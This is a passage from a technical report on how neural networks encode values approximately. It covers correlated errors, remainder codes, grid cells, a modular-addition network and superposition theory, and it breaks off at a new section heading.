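Adding more estimates hardly helps in the correlated case. Averaging a hundred gives an error of about 2.3, and the error can't fall below *s*√*r*, which is 2.24 here, however many are averaged. A correlation of 0.2 means that a fifth of each estimate's variance comes from an error they all share, and averaging removes only the part that differs. The average of the 25 correlated estimates is about as accurate as the average of 4.3 independent ones, and an unlimited number would be as accurate as 5.

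Haiku's counting heads share at least one source of error, the "@@" that they wrongly treat as a line break, and adding more heads of the same kind wouldn't remove it. On ordinary text, their errors may be largely independent. The five heads in layer 0 give a typical error of about 11 characters, and all eleven heads in the first two layers give about 7. If eleven equally good heads had independent errors, we would expect a typical error of 11 × √(5/11), or about 7.4 characters. This is weak evidence for independence, because the layer-1 heads also refine the layer-0 estimate, and the improvement may come from that instead of averaging.

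The formula also covers errors that tend to cancel. If *r* is −0.04, the average of the 25 estimates has a typical error of only 0.2 characters, and at −1/24 the errors cancel completely. A network whose parts err in opposite directions therefore needs far fewer parts for the same precision than one whose parts err independently.

### From a small error to none

An average is still approximate, but a count has to be a whole number, so a readout can round the average. If the average has a typical error of 1 character, rounding gives the right count only 38 per cent of the time. Reaching 99 per cent takes about 660 independent estimates. If the estimates' errors have a correlation of 0.2, rounding gives the right count less than 20 per cent of the time, however many estimates there are.

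Rounding picks one value from a set of candidates, and errors in such a choice become rare very quickly once the noise is small compared with the gaps between candidates. Frady, Kleyko and Sommer (2017), in *Theory of the superposition principle for randomized connectionist representations in neural networks*, worked this out for a network that stores a sequence of letters in one vector. Each letter has its own random vector, which the network transforms according to the letter's position before adding it to the total. To recover the letter at a given position, the readout computes how well the total matches each of the *D* possible letters at that position and picks the best match.

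Each match score is a sum over *N* neurons. A single neuron reveals very little, because most of its activation comes from the other letters in the sequence. The gap between the right letter's average score and a wrong letter's grows in proportion to *N*, while the noise grows only as √*N*. If *s* is the ratio of the gap to the noise, the chance of picking the right letter is about

[Φ(*s*/√2)]^(*D* − 1),

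where Φ(*x*) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below *x*. Suppose there are 27 candidates, and that a single neuron's gap is a tenth of its noise. With 2,500 neurons, *s* is 5 and the readout makes a mistake about once in 190 attempts. With 10,000 neurons, *s* is 10 and the chance of a mistake is about one in fifty billion. The same fourfold increase would only halve the error of an average.

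This result also assumes that the neurons' contributions are independent. Even then, noise from other stored letters limits such networks' capacity to about half a bit per neuron.

### Remainder codes

The parts of an encoding can also give different pieces of information about a value, rather than separate estimates of it. For example, a network can encode a count by its remainders after division by 5, 6 and 7, which for 47 are 2, 5 and 5. With one neuron for each possible remainder, it needs 18 neurons. Each neuron gives little information by itself. The one for a remainder of 2 after division by 5 is on for a fifth of all counts (2, 7, 12 and so on). But because no two of 5, 6 and 7 share a factor greater than 1, the three remainders together identify any count from 0 to 209.

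A small mistake in one remainder can cause a large mistake in the count. If the readout misreads the first remainder of 47 as 3 instead of 2, it gets 173. No line in this example has 173 characters, so the readout can detect the mistake. It would not detect a misreading of 0, 1 or 4, because these give 5, 131 and 89, which are all possible counts. Three remainders would reveal every mistake in a single remainder only if the counts stayed below 30, because any two remainders would then identify the count.

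Adding the remainder after division by 11 makes any single mistake detectable in the full range from 0 to 149. Adding the remainder after division by 13 as well makes any single mistake correctable. The full code for 47 is then 2, 5, 5, 3, 8. If the readout gets the first remainder wrong and receives 4, 5, 5, 3, 8, the count 47 still matches four of the five. A wrong count can match at most three, as 89 does. This works because any three of the remainders identify a number up to at least 209, so two different counts in the range can share at most two remainders.

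For the same reason, the readout can recover the exact count after losing any two whole groups of neurons, if it knows which groups are missing. These could be the groups for 11 and 13, which contain 24 of the code's 42 neurons. Three copies of the binary digits need only 24 neurons and also correct any single mistake, but losing two copies of the same digit can make the majority vote fail.

### Grid cells

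Rats and mice have neurons that work somewhat like a remainder code. Grid cells, in the entorhinal cortex of the brain, fire at regularly spaced places as the animal moves around. They are grouped into modules, and cells in the same module have the same spacing, or period, so a module gives the animal's position within a period but not which period it is in. *Position Estimation Based on Grid Cells and Self-Growing Self-Organizing Map* describes the modules with the same theorem that lets the remainders after dividing by 5, 6 and 7 identify a whole number from 0 to 209. Because positions are continuous and neurons are noisy, each module gives only an approximate remainder.

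In the supporting information to their paper in *Nature Neuroscience*, Sreenivasan and Fiete (2011) compared this code with an ordinary population code, in which each neuron responds around a single preferred value. They encoded the brightness of each pixel in an image, from 0 to 255. The grid code had 18 modules of 50 neurons, with periods from 10 to 78, and the noise in each module was a tenth of its period. The ordinary code had all 900 neurons in one population, 18 times the size of a module, so its noise relative to its range was smaller than a module's by a factor of √18.

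That still leaves the ordinary code with a typical error of 256 × 0.1/√18, or about 6 levels of brightness. In the grid code, the module with the shortest period has an error of 1 level. It responds identically to 42 and 52, but the other modules resolve that ambiguity. Weighting all 18 by their precision gives an error of about 0.6 levels, as long as the readout never picks a brightness a whole period away from the right one.

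The difference matters most when a system must reuse its own output. Sreenivasan and Fiete put the images through 20 rounds of added noise and decoding. If errors from successive rounds are independent, they accumulate to about 27 levels with the ordinary code and 2.7 with the grid code. The simulated images fit this estimate, ending up badly degraded with the ordinary code but close to the originals with the grid code.

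When the range is much larger than the periods, the ratio of the grid code's error to the ordinary code's shrinks exponentially with the number of periods. Giving the ordinary detectors a mixture of widths doesn't produce this advantage, because each still has only one peak. The grid code loses some local precision because it uses part of its capacity to rule out distant values. The calculation assumes that noise is independent across neurons, so shared errors could reduce the benefit.

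Vágó and Ujfalussy (2018), in *Robust and efficient coding with grid cells*, found that the capacity of a noiseless grid code depends very sensitively on the choice of periods. With noisy neurons and a realistic number of modules, however, even random periods were nearly optimal. A learning process could therefore arrive at a good code of this kind without precisely tuning the periods to avoid common factors.

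### A trained network that combines noisy votes

The codes described so far are designed or biological. In *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) examined one that emerged from ordinary training. Their network adds two numbers on a clock with 23 hours, so that 15 + 10 gives 2. It has a single layer of 512 ReLU neurons between the inputs and the 23 possible answers. The researchers trained it on all 529 pairs of numbers with cross-entropy loss, and it learned to answer every one correctly.

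Each neuron ended up with a single frequency. Its input weight for the number *j* is proportional to cos(ω*j* + φ), where ω is 2π*k*/23 for a whole number *k* from 1 to 11, and the phase φ determines where the wave starts. Its output weight for the answer *j* is another cosine with the same frequency and twice the phase, cos(ω*j* + 2φ). All 11 frequencies occur, and the phases within each are spread almost evenly around the circle. The waves have nearly the same height in every neuron, so no neuron dominates.

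He and colleagues explain the calculation with neurons that square their input, because the algebra is simpler than for ReLU neurons. For inputs *x* and *y*, one neuron adds an amount to the score of answer *j* that is proportional to

cos²(ω(*x* − *y*)/2) × [cos(ω(*x* + *y* − *j*)) + 2 cos(ω*j* + 2φ) + cos(ω(*x* + *y* + *j*) + 4φ)].

Inside the brackets, cos(ω(*x* + *y* − *j*)) is the useful signal, because it is largest when *j* is the correct answer. The other two terms are noise that depends on the neuron's phase. If neurons with the same frequency have evenly spread phases, these terms cancel while the signals add. Three neurons with phases of 0, 60 and 120 degrees are enough to cancel the noise exactly, whereas averaging three independent errors would shrink them only by a factor of √3.

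One frequency still gives a coarse answer. For *k* = 1, the signal is only 4 per cent lower at the answers next to the correct one than at the correct one. The factor in front of the brackets is also almost zero for some pairs. When *x* and *y* differ by 11, it is 0.005 for *k* = 1, so the neurons at that frequency contribute almost nothing. For *k* = 2 it is 0.98. Each frequency is weak on different pairs, so when all 11 are added, the stronger ones compensate for the weaker ones.

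The sum is almost an ideal detector for the correct answer. For 3 + 8, with each frequency's signal scaled to a maximum of 1 before the front factor is applied, the correct answer 11 scores 5.25. The answers 6 and 16, which are twice 3 and twice 8, each score 2.375, and the other twenty each score −0.5. He and colleagues call the sum a "flawed indicator" because of these two false peaks. The correct answer still has the highest score, and larger weights increase its probability. The softmax function, which turns scores into probabilities, would give 11 a probability of 85 per cent at this scale and 99.998 per cent if the scores were four times as large.

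This idealised network is also redundant. Deleting every neuron of one frequency reduces the correct answer's lead over a false peak by at most 0.5, out of 2.875, and its lead over any other answer by at most 2, out of 5.75. All 529 answers would therefore still be correct, though less certain, if any two of the 11 frequencies were deleted.

He and colleagues tested how much the variety matters by building 128-neuron networks to the same pattern but with restricted frequencies or phases. With one frequency, the average loss was 1.64. It fell to 0.60 with two, 0.029 with four and about 3 × 10⁻⁸ with eight. With all 11, it was 7.4 × 10⁻¹⁵, close to the 6 × 10⁻¹⁵ that the formula predicts.

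In the phase tests, all the frequencies were present, but the phases covered only part of the circle. The middle column gives the share of the larger noise term that remains after averaging over evenly spaced phases in that range.

| Range of phases | Larger noise term remaining | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| 72° | 76% | 4.82 |
| 144° | 23% | 0.002 |
| 216° | 16% | 1.2 × 10⁻⁹ |
| 288° | 19% | 3.5 × 10⁻⁷ |
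| 360° | 0% | 7.4 × 10⁻¹⁵ |

The network with the narrowest range had a loss above 3.14, which is the loss from giving all 23 answers the same probability. It had as many neurons as the best network, but its neurons erred in the same direction. The difference in remaining noise explains why the loss is higher at 288 degrees than at 216.

The trained network uses ReLU neurons, so the explanation in terms of squares needs a separate check. He and colleagues replaced the ReLU function after training, without changing any weights. Accuracy stayed at 100 per cent with squares or absolute values, but fell to about 4 per cent, no better than guessing, with cubes or no nonlinearity at all. This fits their account, because a ReLU is half its input plus half the input's absolute value, and evenly spread phases cancel the first part.

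### How training spreads the work

At the start of training, each neuron's weights are random and contain a mixture of all 11 frequencies. If the weights are also small, the network gives every answer nearly the same probability, and neurons have almost no effect on one another's training. The frequencies inside a neuron then grow separately. For a frequency with input magnitude α, output magnitude β and misalignment *D* (twice the input phase minus the output phase), He and colleagues derive approximate growth rates, with *p* = 23 here:

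*d*α/*dt* ≈ 2*p*αβ cos *D* and *d*β/*dt* ≈ *p*α² cos *D*.

Training also drives *D* towards zero, which makes the output phase twice the input phase. A frequency grows faster the better aligned it is and the larger it gets. Suppose two frequencies in a neuron are already aligned, and α and β stay in proportion, so that each frequency's growth rate is proportional to the square of its size. A small head start then decides which frequency the neuron ends up with. If their sizes start at 1 and 0.8, the second has reached only 2.9 by the time the first reaches 10, and 3.8 by the time the first reaches 100.

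He and colleagues call this a lottery, because random initial weights determine the winner. Each neuron has its own starting point, so the neurons can become different without any coordination between them. *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a later paper from the same group, proves this for a wider class of operations that includes modular addition. With suitable random initial weights, every frequency is equally likely to win in a neuron, and the phases are evenly distributed whichever frequency wins.

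Both proofs analyse the weights as sums of waves. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2026) objects that the modular-addition proof therefore presupposes the pattern it should explain, and derives the waves from the training data instead. Adding 1 to *x* shifts every answer by one place, and sines and cosines are the natural components of such shifts. In the paper's experiments, weight decay, a penalty that constantly shrinks the weights, also set a threshold that most neurons failed to reach. These neurons faded towards zero, and the few that grew were concentrated on one frequency. The number of spare neurons left can therefore depend on the penalty as well as on the initial width.

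Frequencies that lose the lottery can hurt generalisation when some of the data are missing. He et al. also trained a network on three quarters of the pairs, with strong weight decay. It first reached 100 per cent accuracy on the training pairs and about 70 per cent on the rest, where it was right only on pairs it had seen in the opposite order. Its neurons still contained remnants of other frequencies, which fitted the training examples but didn't help on new ones. As weight decay removed these remnants, accuracy on the unseen pairs rose towards 100 per cent.

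These results come from small two-layer networks trained on a very regular task. The main experiment had almost as many neurons as training examples, and the neurons had no other task to perform. He et al. note that training can succeed with fewer neurons, but the phases and frequencies spread evenly only when there are many. The proofs also rely on squared activations and small initial weights. In practice, training with squared activations tends to be unstable, because a few neurons outgrow the rest. The study shows that gradient descent can produce an exact encoding from coarse parts, but not how often this happens in a language model, where thousands of features share the same neurons.

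### What the readout has to do

Diverse errors are useful only if a later part of the network combines the coarse parts correctly. A weighted sum of coarse detectors varies smoothly, so nearby values have similar effects. Hinton and colleagues concluded that such a sum works well only if the right response to a value is roughly the average of the right responses to its neighbours. This condition holds for many spatial tasks but fails at the edge of a line of text, where a single character can reverse the right prediction.

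The last layer of a language model can easily make sharp choices because it scores every possible token and the softmax function exaggerates small differences in score. Inner layers use weighted sums, attention and simple nonlinear functions, and they must pass on a result that other layers can use. Hinton and colleagues warned that coarse-coded values tend to become coarser each time they interact, and suggested that active units may need to suppress their neighbours to prevent this. Something similar may happen in Haiku, because its vectors for neighbouring counts become more distinct over the first few layers.

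A researcher can't tell how precise the whole encoding is by measuring its parts one at a time. In the averaging example, each estimate has an error of 5 characters whether the correlation between errors is 0 or 0.2, so the researcher has to measure how the errors vary together.

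## Why limited width makes encodings approximate

The clock network had 512 neurons and only one kind of sum to compute. A language model has to fit thousands of unrelated features into the same residual stream, and this crowding is the usual explanation for its approximate encodings. The explanation has three premises: text has more useful features than the stream has dimensions, only a few of them are active at any one token, and later layers can tolerate small errors in the values they read. If all three are true, training can lower the loss by giving features overlapping directions. The network then represents more features, but every value it reads includes some interference from other features.

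### When features share dimensions

Elhage and colleagues built the standard toy model of this trade-off. Its input *x* is a list of feature values. Each value is 0 with a fixed probability, called the sparsity, and otherwise a random number between 0 and 1. An encoder *W* compresses the list into a shorter one, *h* = *Wx*, so each column of *W* is the direction of one feature. The readout uses the same weights in reverse, adds a bias *b* and applies a ReLU:

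*x*′ = ReLU(*W*ᵀ*Wx* + *b*).

The loss is the squared error on each feature, multiplied by that feature's importance. The network only has to return the features, not compute anything new from them.

In one experiment the network had two dimensions for five features of different importance. When every feature was always active, it gave the two most important ones a dimension each and dropped the other three. At 80 per cent sparsity it stored four features in two pairs, with the two features in each pair pointing in opposite directions, and at 90 per cent it arranged all five in a pentagon. Two or more features are active together on 26 per cent of inputs at 80 per cent sparsity and on 8 per cent at 90 per cent sparsity. Without the ReLU, a network of this kind never represents more features than it has dimensions, however sparse they are.

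The loss of the network without a ReLU shows why. It is roughly

Σ *I*ᵢ(1 − |*W*ᵢ|²)² + Σ *I*ⱼ(*W*ᵢ·*W*ⱼ)²,

where *I*ᵢ is the importance of feature *i*, *W*ᵢ is its direction, and the second sum covers every ordered pair of different features. The first sum is the cost of leaving features out, and the second is the cost of interference. Suppose there are two features of importance 1 and a single dimension. Dropping one feature costs 1. Giving them the opposite directions 1 and −1 costs 2, because each disturbs the readout of the other. With a ReLU, the disturbance is negative and becomes zero, so sharing costs nothing as long as only one feature is active at a time.

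Sharing does cost something when both are active. For the two on–off features described earlier, which share the number *h*, Shi and colleagues work out how much. If each feature is on independently with probability *p*, the ReLU readout gets both wrong with probability *p*², and the variance of each feature is *p*(1 − *p*). So each feature's score is

*R*² = 1 − *p*/(1 − *p*),

which is 0.89 for *p* = 0.1 and approaches 1 as the features become rarer, while the best linear readout stays at 1/2.

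Sharing a dimension gives a total squared error of 2*p*². If the network instead drops one feature and always guesses its average, the error is *p*(1 − *p*), so sharing is better whenever *p* is below 1/3. If one feature has a fraction *I* of the other's importance, the limit falls to *I*/(1 + 2*I*). A feature a tenth as important as its partner should therefore share the dimension only if each is on less than 8 per cent of the time. When Elhage and colleagues varied sparsity and importance in small trained networks, the solutions changed abruptly at such boundaries, from ignoring a feature to making it share a dimension or giving it its own.

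### Why readouts shrink values

The ReLU removes negative interference, but in a pentagon some of the interference is positive. Each direction has two neighbours 72° away, and its overlap with each is cos 72°, or 0.31. If one feature has the value 1, the outputs for its two neighbours are 0.31 when they should be 0. The total squared error is 2 × 0.31², or 0.19.

A negative bias reduces this error by subtracting a fixed amount from every reading. Subtracting 0.31 would bring the neighbours to zero, but the active feature would then read 0.69. The squared error is lowest when the bias subtracts 0.21, which makes the active feature read 0.79 and each neighbour 0.10. This cuts the error to 0.06, a third of its value without the bias. The readout underestimates active features because this adds less error than it removes from the inactive ones.

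Larger weights can restore the lost size. If the network multiplies every reading by 1.45 and then subtracts 0.45, a feature with the value 1 reads exactly 1 and its neighbours read 0. But a feature with the value 0.5 reads 0.28, so rescaling distorts graded features even though it works for on–off ones. It also amplifies the interference when two features are active together.

*Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues, 2026) gives a larger example with 50 on–off features in 25 dimensions. Every pair of directions overlaps by exactly 1/7, either positively or negatively. With six features active, an inactive feature's reading is at most 6/7, so a bias of −6/7 silences all the inactive ones. In the example, the six active features' readings stay above zero but are much too low, and multiplying them by 7/3 brings them back to around 1. This depends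 on a favourable combination of six. By the paper's theorem, these directions work for every combination only if no more than three features are active, because with four the interference can make an active feature's reading as low as an inactive one's.

### How large the interference is in a wide model

Random directions in a wide space overlap very little, even without a special arrangement such as a pentagon. In *m* dimensions, the squared overlaps of a unit vector with *m* perpendicular axes add up to 1, so its squared overlap with a random direction averages 1/*m*. *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (Liu, Liu and Gore, 2025) bases its account of model size on this average. In 4,096 dimensions, a typical overlap is √(1/4,096), or about 0.016. A set of 100,000 random directions contains five billion pairs, and on average fewer than one of them overlaps by more than 0.1.

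Small overlaps add up when many features are active. If 50 features each have the value 1, the errors they add to any other feature's readout are independent, so the variances add and the typical interference at a width of 4,096 is √(50/4,096), or about 0.11. This estimate depends on the number of active features, not the total number.

An error of 0.11 matters a lot for a graded value. If a model stored a character count from 0 to 149 along one such direction, scaled to between 0 and 1, the count would typically be off by 16 characters. Haiku's count lies on a curve through six dimensions, and its probe error was about five characters.

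The same interference is almost harmless for yes-or-no features. If a feature is counted as active when its readout is above 0.5, errors occur only if the interference exceeds 4.5 times its typical size. The table gives the results for random directions with 50 of 100,000 features active.

| Dimensions | Typical overlap | Typical interference | Inactive features that read as active, per input |
|---|---|---|---|
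| 1,024 | 0.031 | 0.22 | about 1,200 |
| 2,048 | 0.022 | 0.16 | about 70 |
| 4,096 | 0.016 | 0.11 | 0.3 |
| 8,192 | 0.011 | 0.08 | less than 0.00001 |

An encoding in 4,096 dimensions can thus be approximate for a length and very nearly exact for "this text is in French".

Sparse optimisation can recover more from the same vector than a weighted sum can, because it uses the fact that few features are active. It searches for the feature values with the smallest total size that would produce exactly that vector. Shi and colleagues compare the widths the two methods need to recover every combination of *k* active features out of *n*. A single linear map, allowed a small fixed error, needs a width of order *k*² log *n*. Sparse optimisation recovers the values exactly with a width of order *k* log(*n*/*k*) if the directions are suitable, and random ones usually are. For 50 active features out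 of 100,000, these widths are about 29,000 and 380. Both figures leave out constant factors, so only the contrast between them is informative.

The figure of 29,000 is far higher than the 4,096 dimensions that do quite well in the table with a weighted sum and a threshold, because the theorem covers every combination of features, including those whose overlaps all happen to add up, while the table covers typical ones. Ivanitskiy and colleagues find the same gap for a ReLU readout. On typical inputs, the number of active features it can identify grows almost in proportion to the width, but a guarantee for every input holds only up to about the square root of the width. Training rewards low average loss, so a language model can tolerate rare bad combinations.

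A transformer layer has no built-in equivalent of the search used in sparse optimisation, although several layers together might approximate one. If two inputs produce the same vector, no readout can separate them. Ivanitskiy and colleagues illustrate this by representing red, green and blue as three directions in a plane, 120 degrees apart. A dark red, with a third of full red and no green or blue, lands on the same point as a salmon pink with full red and two thirds each of green and blue. The ambiguity disappears if at most two of the three colours are ever active.

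Overlap also disturbs calculations. In *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, an informal note with preliminary results, Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) trained small networks to pass 100 features through 20 dimensions. Each feature should affect only itself, but the effective weight from one feature to another is the overlap of their directions, which can't be zero for every pair. A second network, trained from a different random start, had the same useful weights, but its unwanted weights were unrelated to those in the first. The unwanted weights depended on how each network happened to arrange its features, as one would expect if they are noise.

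### Evidence from language models

Features certainly outnumber dimensions if every token counts as a feature. Liu and colleagues point out that a language model represents more than fifty thousand tokens in a space of a few thousand dimensions at most. Nobody has a complete list of the more abstract features in the middle layers. The researchers chose the ten-million-entry size of the dictionary for Haiku, so it is not a count of the model's features. Elhage and colleagues tentatively define a feature as a property that a large enough network would reliably represent with a dedicated neuron, and they concede that this definition is slightly circular.

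The argument for sparsity is also mostly general. Most tokens have nothing to do with Martin Luther King, to take an example from Elhage and colleagues, and a sentence contains far fewer words than the vocabulary. These observations don't establish whether 20 or 500 features are active at a typical token, a difference that would change the interference fivefold. But sharing doesn't require extreme sparsity. Shi and colleagues describe a related model, by Scherlis and others, in which sharing can be beneficial if a feature's distribution has heavier tails than a normal distribution. An on–off feature meets this condition if it is on for less than about 21 per cent of inputs.

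Later layers can tolerate more error in some features than in others. A slight error in the model's estimate of how formal a text is usually does little harm, but the character count needs to be accurate near the edge of a line.

Liu and colleagues tested the whole argument by asking how the loss should fall as models get wider. They used a version of the toy model with 1,000 features, one of them active on average, and between 10 and 100 dimensions. They controlled the degree of superposition by changing the weight decay. Strong decay shrank the directions of rare features to nothing, so the network represented only about as many features as it had dimensions. With weak or negative decay, which pushes every direction towards length 1, nearly all the features were represented, with overlapping directions.

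If the network drops features, its loss depends on how often those features occur. If it overlaps features instead, the squared error comes from their squared overlaps, which average 1/*m* in a network of width *m*, so the loss should be inversely proportional to width. The loss in the toy networks followed this pattern when features were about equally common, but it fell faster with width when their frequencies were very uneven.

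The researchers then analysed four families of open language models, OPT, GPT-2, Qwen and Pythia, with about 100 million to 70 billion parameters. They separated the part of the loss that depends on model size from a part that doesn't, such as the unpredictability of language itself. The size-dependent part fell as width to the power −0.91 ± 0.04. Published results for Chinchilla, another family of models, imply an exponent of −0.88. Doubling the width therefore removes a little under half of the size-dependent loss.

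If models dropped features, we would expect a much smaller improvement. Liu and colleagues found that token frequencies are roughly proportional to 1/rank. Suppose a model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens represented only the most common ones, one per dimension, and ignored the rest. Going from 1,000 to 2,000 dimensions would multiply the total frequency of ignored tokens by ln 25/ln 50, a fall of only 18 per cent.

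The match with overlapping features is still indirect. The directions for tokens in the models' last layer have mean squared overlaps of about 1/*m*, but random directions have the same average, so an untrained layer would also pass this test. Wider models are also usually deeper, and the researchers' explanation of why this doesn't distort the exponent is an assumption about how designers balance width and depth. Shi and colleagues add that a result about the last layer doesn't identify what causes the loss in the rest of the network.

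Redundancy could also explain the same exponent. Liu and colleagues mention an earlier theory in which many parts of a network do the same task with independent noise. A wider network averages more of these parts, so its squared error also falls as 1/width. They think this theory applies to networks with spare capacity, so it is less relevant to language models. They may be right, but we can't distinguish crowding from averaging by the exponent alone.

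### When overlap helps

Most of these calculations assume that features occur independently. In real text they don't, and *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues, 2026) shows that overlap can then improve a readout. In the simplest case, again two features in one dimension, the network stores their sum, and a linear readout can explain (1 + ρ)/2 of the variance of each, where ρ is their correlation. That is half for independent features and 90 per cent for a correlation of 0.8, without any ReLU. At that correlation, storing the features in opposite directions, the best arrangement for rare independent features, would let the linear readout explain only 10 per cent.

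Prieto and colleagues trained the toy model of Elhage and colleagues on real word statistics. Each input listed which of 10,000 common words occurred in a Wikipedia passage, and the model had to reconstruct the list after compressing it to between a few hundred and a thousand dimensions. The directions for the months formed a circle in calendar order, because neighbouring months tend to occur in the same passages. These directions overlapped, yet a linear readout recovered the months with an *R*² of 0.98. The direction for "Christmas" was close to the one for "December", so the presence of either word raised the reading for the other. When a passage mentioned every month, their effects on the reading for "Christmas" nearly cancelled.

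"Beatles" is a more extreme case. When it was the only word in the input, the network barely recovered it. In real passages its *R*² was above 0.5, and in 81 per cent of the passages that contained the word, the other words improved the reading. The ReLU and a negative bias suppressed most false readings in passages about similar subjects that didn't mention the Beatles.

So the two uses of overlap coexist in one network. With 800 dimensions, the 522 most frequent words passed a linear recovery test at a threshold of 0.5, and 4,073 others passed only with a nonlinear readout. The toy network is much simpler than a language model, and the researchers don't have a full theory of when each mechanism dominates. But similar circles and clusters of related features also appear in real language models, and independent features wouldn't produce them.

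Weight decay strengthened the clusters of related words in the word experiment, whereas Liu and colleagues used it to get rid of superposition. These results are consistent because the effect of weight decay depends on whether the features are correlated. Giving *n* features a direction of length 1 each makes the squared weights add up to *n*, and weight decay penalises that sum. When features are independent, the network can reduce the sum to about *m* only by dropping all but *m* of them, but when they are correlated, it can reach the same sum by giving related words short, overlapping directions that support one another.

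Correlation changes the kind of error too. Random interference makes a reading too high or too low by chance, whereas interference from related words pulls it towards what usually occurs in such a passage. Correlation also makes an encoding somewhat redundant, because part of the evidence for "Beatles" is stored under the names of the band's members. This redundancy comes from the text rather than from the network making a spare copy.

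Circles can also form because a network calculates with sines and cosines. Prieto and colleagues found such circles in networks they trained on clock arithmetic, where the inputs are uncorrelated. The curve for Haiku's character count may well come from calculation too, since Haiku uses it to compare two lengths.

### What extra width would buy

If the number of active features stayed the same, doubling the width from 4,096 to 8,192 would reduce typical interference from 0.11 to 0.08. Graded values would become slightly more precise, and mistakes about yes-or-no features would almost disappear.

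But training may use the added width to represent more features rather than to represent the same ones more exactly. In toy networks with many equally important features, Elhage and colleagues found that doubling the number of dimensions doubled the number of features represented. Twice as many features are then active at once, so the interference in each readout stays the same despite the extra dimensions.

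Overlap becomes unnecessary only when there is a dimension for every feature. Prieto and colleagues saw this with 12 features, whose directions became perpendicular as the width approached 12. For language models, Liu and colleagues expect the loss caused by limited width to disappear when the width reaches the size of the vocabulary, or later if language has more independent features than tokens. The width at which sharing stops being worthwhile also depends on the loss function. Even ample width wouldn't guarantee one feature per neuron, because random starting weights can leave features sharing neurons, and computing new features can take more width than storing existing ones.

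Limited width doesn't explain why a model would store the same thing several times. Random directions spread every feature over all 4,096 dimensions, so losing any one dimension hardly matters. If half the dimensions are deleted and the readout is rescaled to compensate, graded values stay fairly accurate, with an error of 0.16 instead of 0.11. But as the table's row for 2,048 dimensions shows, about 70 inactive features are then read as active on each input, more than the 50 that really are active.

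To withstand that damage without making more mistakes, the network would have to start with 8,192 dimensions, and it could use the additional 4,096 to represent new features instead. The toy model's loss rewards representing new features but not protecting against deletion, because nothing is deleted during training. Crowding should therefore make encodings approximate and leave little room for copies. If a language model does keep copies, as Haiku may with its several sets of boundary heads, the reason must be something other than limited width.

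## Squared error, higher powers and cross-entropy compared

A layer with fewer neurons than features can encode a few features exactly and drop the rest, or encode all of them approximately. Which option has the lower loss depends on how the loss function weights one large error against many small ones. In the simplest case, both options have the same squared error.

### Why squared error produces a tie

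Take a network with *T* features and *D* neurons, where *D* is smaller than *T*. Exactly one feature is active on each input, with the value 1, and every feature is equally likely to be active. An encoder turns the *T* values into *D* activations, and a readout turns those back into *T* outputs, which should equal the inputs. The encoder and readout both compute weighted sums, with no ReLU.

The encoder and readout together amount to a *T* × *T* matrix *M*, whose columns give the outputs for each active feature. The ideal matrix is the identity *I*, which has rank *T*. But *M* has rank at most *D*, because everything passes through *D* neurons.

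For any given encoder, the readout with the lowest squared error makes *M* a projection. It preserves *D* dimensions of the input space and sets the other *T* − *D* to zero. The error, *I* − *M*, is then also a projection, of rank *T* − *D*. The squared entries of a projection of this kind always add up to its rank, so the total squared error over the *T* possible inputs is *T* − *D*, and the average per input is

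1 − *D*/*T*.

The directions of the features don't appear in this formula, so every full-rank encoder gives the same loss. An encoder has full rank when no neuron's activation is a weighted sum of the others'.

The encoder only determines how the error is divided among the features. If an active feature's own output is *h*, its squared error over all the outputs is 1 − *h*. Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026), in *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic*, call *h* the feature's leverage. The leverages of all the features add up to *D*, so the total squared error is the same whether a network gives *D* features a leverage of 1 and the others 0, or gives every feature *D*/*T*.

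Some of the tied encodings are useless. Borobia and colleagues give the example of a network that uses the same set of perpendicular directions twice, once for each half of its features. Each feature then shares its direction with another, so no readout can distinguish which of the two is active.

Linda and Phil, writing on LessWrong, reached the same result from small cases. They showed that arranging three feature directions as a triangle in a plane gives the same loss as dropping a feature, and so does arranging four as a tetrahedron in three dimensions. They conjectured that this holds in general, and the projection argument proves it when only one feature is active at a time. Shi and colleagues give the same limit of *T* − *D* for any linear readout when the features are uncorrelated, with zero mean and equal variance.

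Any small extra pressure can break an exact tie. Linda trained a network on squared error to run many small circuits on a limited number of neurons, and added noise to its inputs. She expected the network to balance using few neurons per circuit, which lets in less noise, against using many, which keeps the circuits distinguishable. Instead, it used almost as few as it could.

Differences in frequency or importance between features also break the tie. A linear network then minimises squared error by encoding the top *D* features exactly, each in its own dimension, and dropping the rest.

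### What the fourth power changes

A network with three features and two neurons shows the effect of raising the error to a higher power. The figures in this comparison were calculated for this report, not taken from a published study. If the network drops one feature, the error matrix has one entry of 1 and eight zeros. If it instead represents the features as three directions 120 degrees apart, the best readout gives 2/3 for the active feature and −1/3 for each of the other two, so all nine errors have a size of 1/3.

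The squares add up to 1 in both cases, because 9 × (1/3)² = 1. The fourth powers add up to 1 for the dropped feature but 9 × (1/3)⁴ = 1/9 for the triangle. For an exponent *q*, the triangle's total is 3^(2 − *q*), so exponents above 2 favour sharing and exponents below 2 favour dropping a feature. With the mean absolute error, where *q* is 1, the triangle's total is three times the dropped feature's.

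The difference is larger with 100 features and 50 neurons. The table gives the average total error per input, again with one active feature and no ReLU. The last two rows assume that every pair of feature directions overlaps by the same amount, which real networks can only approximate.

| Encoding | Active feature reads | Squared error | Fourth power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 features exact, 50 dropped | 1 or 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
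| Two features on each neuron | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.125 |
| Equal overlaps, best readout for squares | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.063 |
| Equal overlaps, best readout for fourth powers | 0.82 | 0.71 | 0.0056 |

In the last row, the active feature reads 0.82 instead of 0.50, but each of the other 99 outputs is off by about 0.08 instead of 0.05. The total squared error is higher, but the fourth power of 0.08 is so small that 99 such errors add less to the loss than the single error of 0.5 they replace. A higher power therefore reduces the largest errors by allowing more small ones, without making the encoding more accurate overall.

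### The dispute over compressed computation

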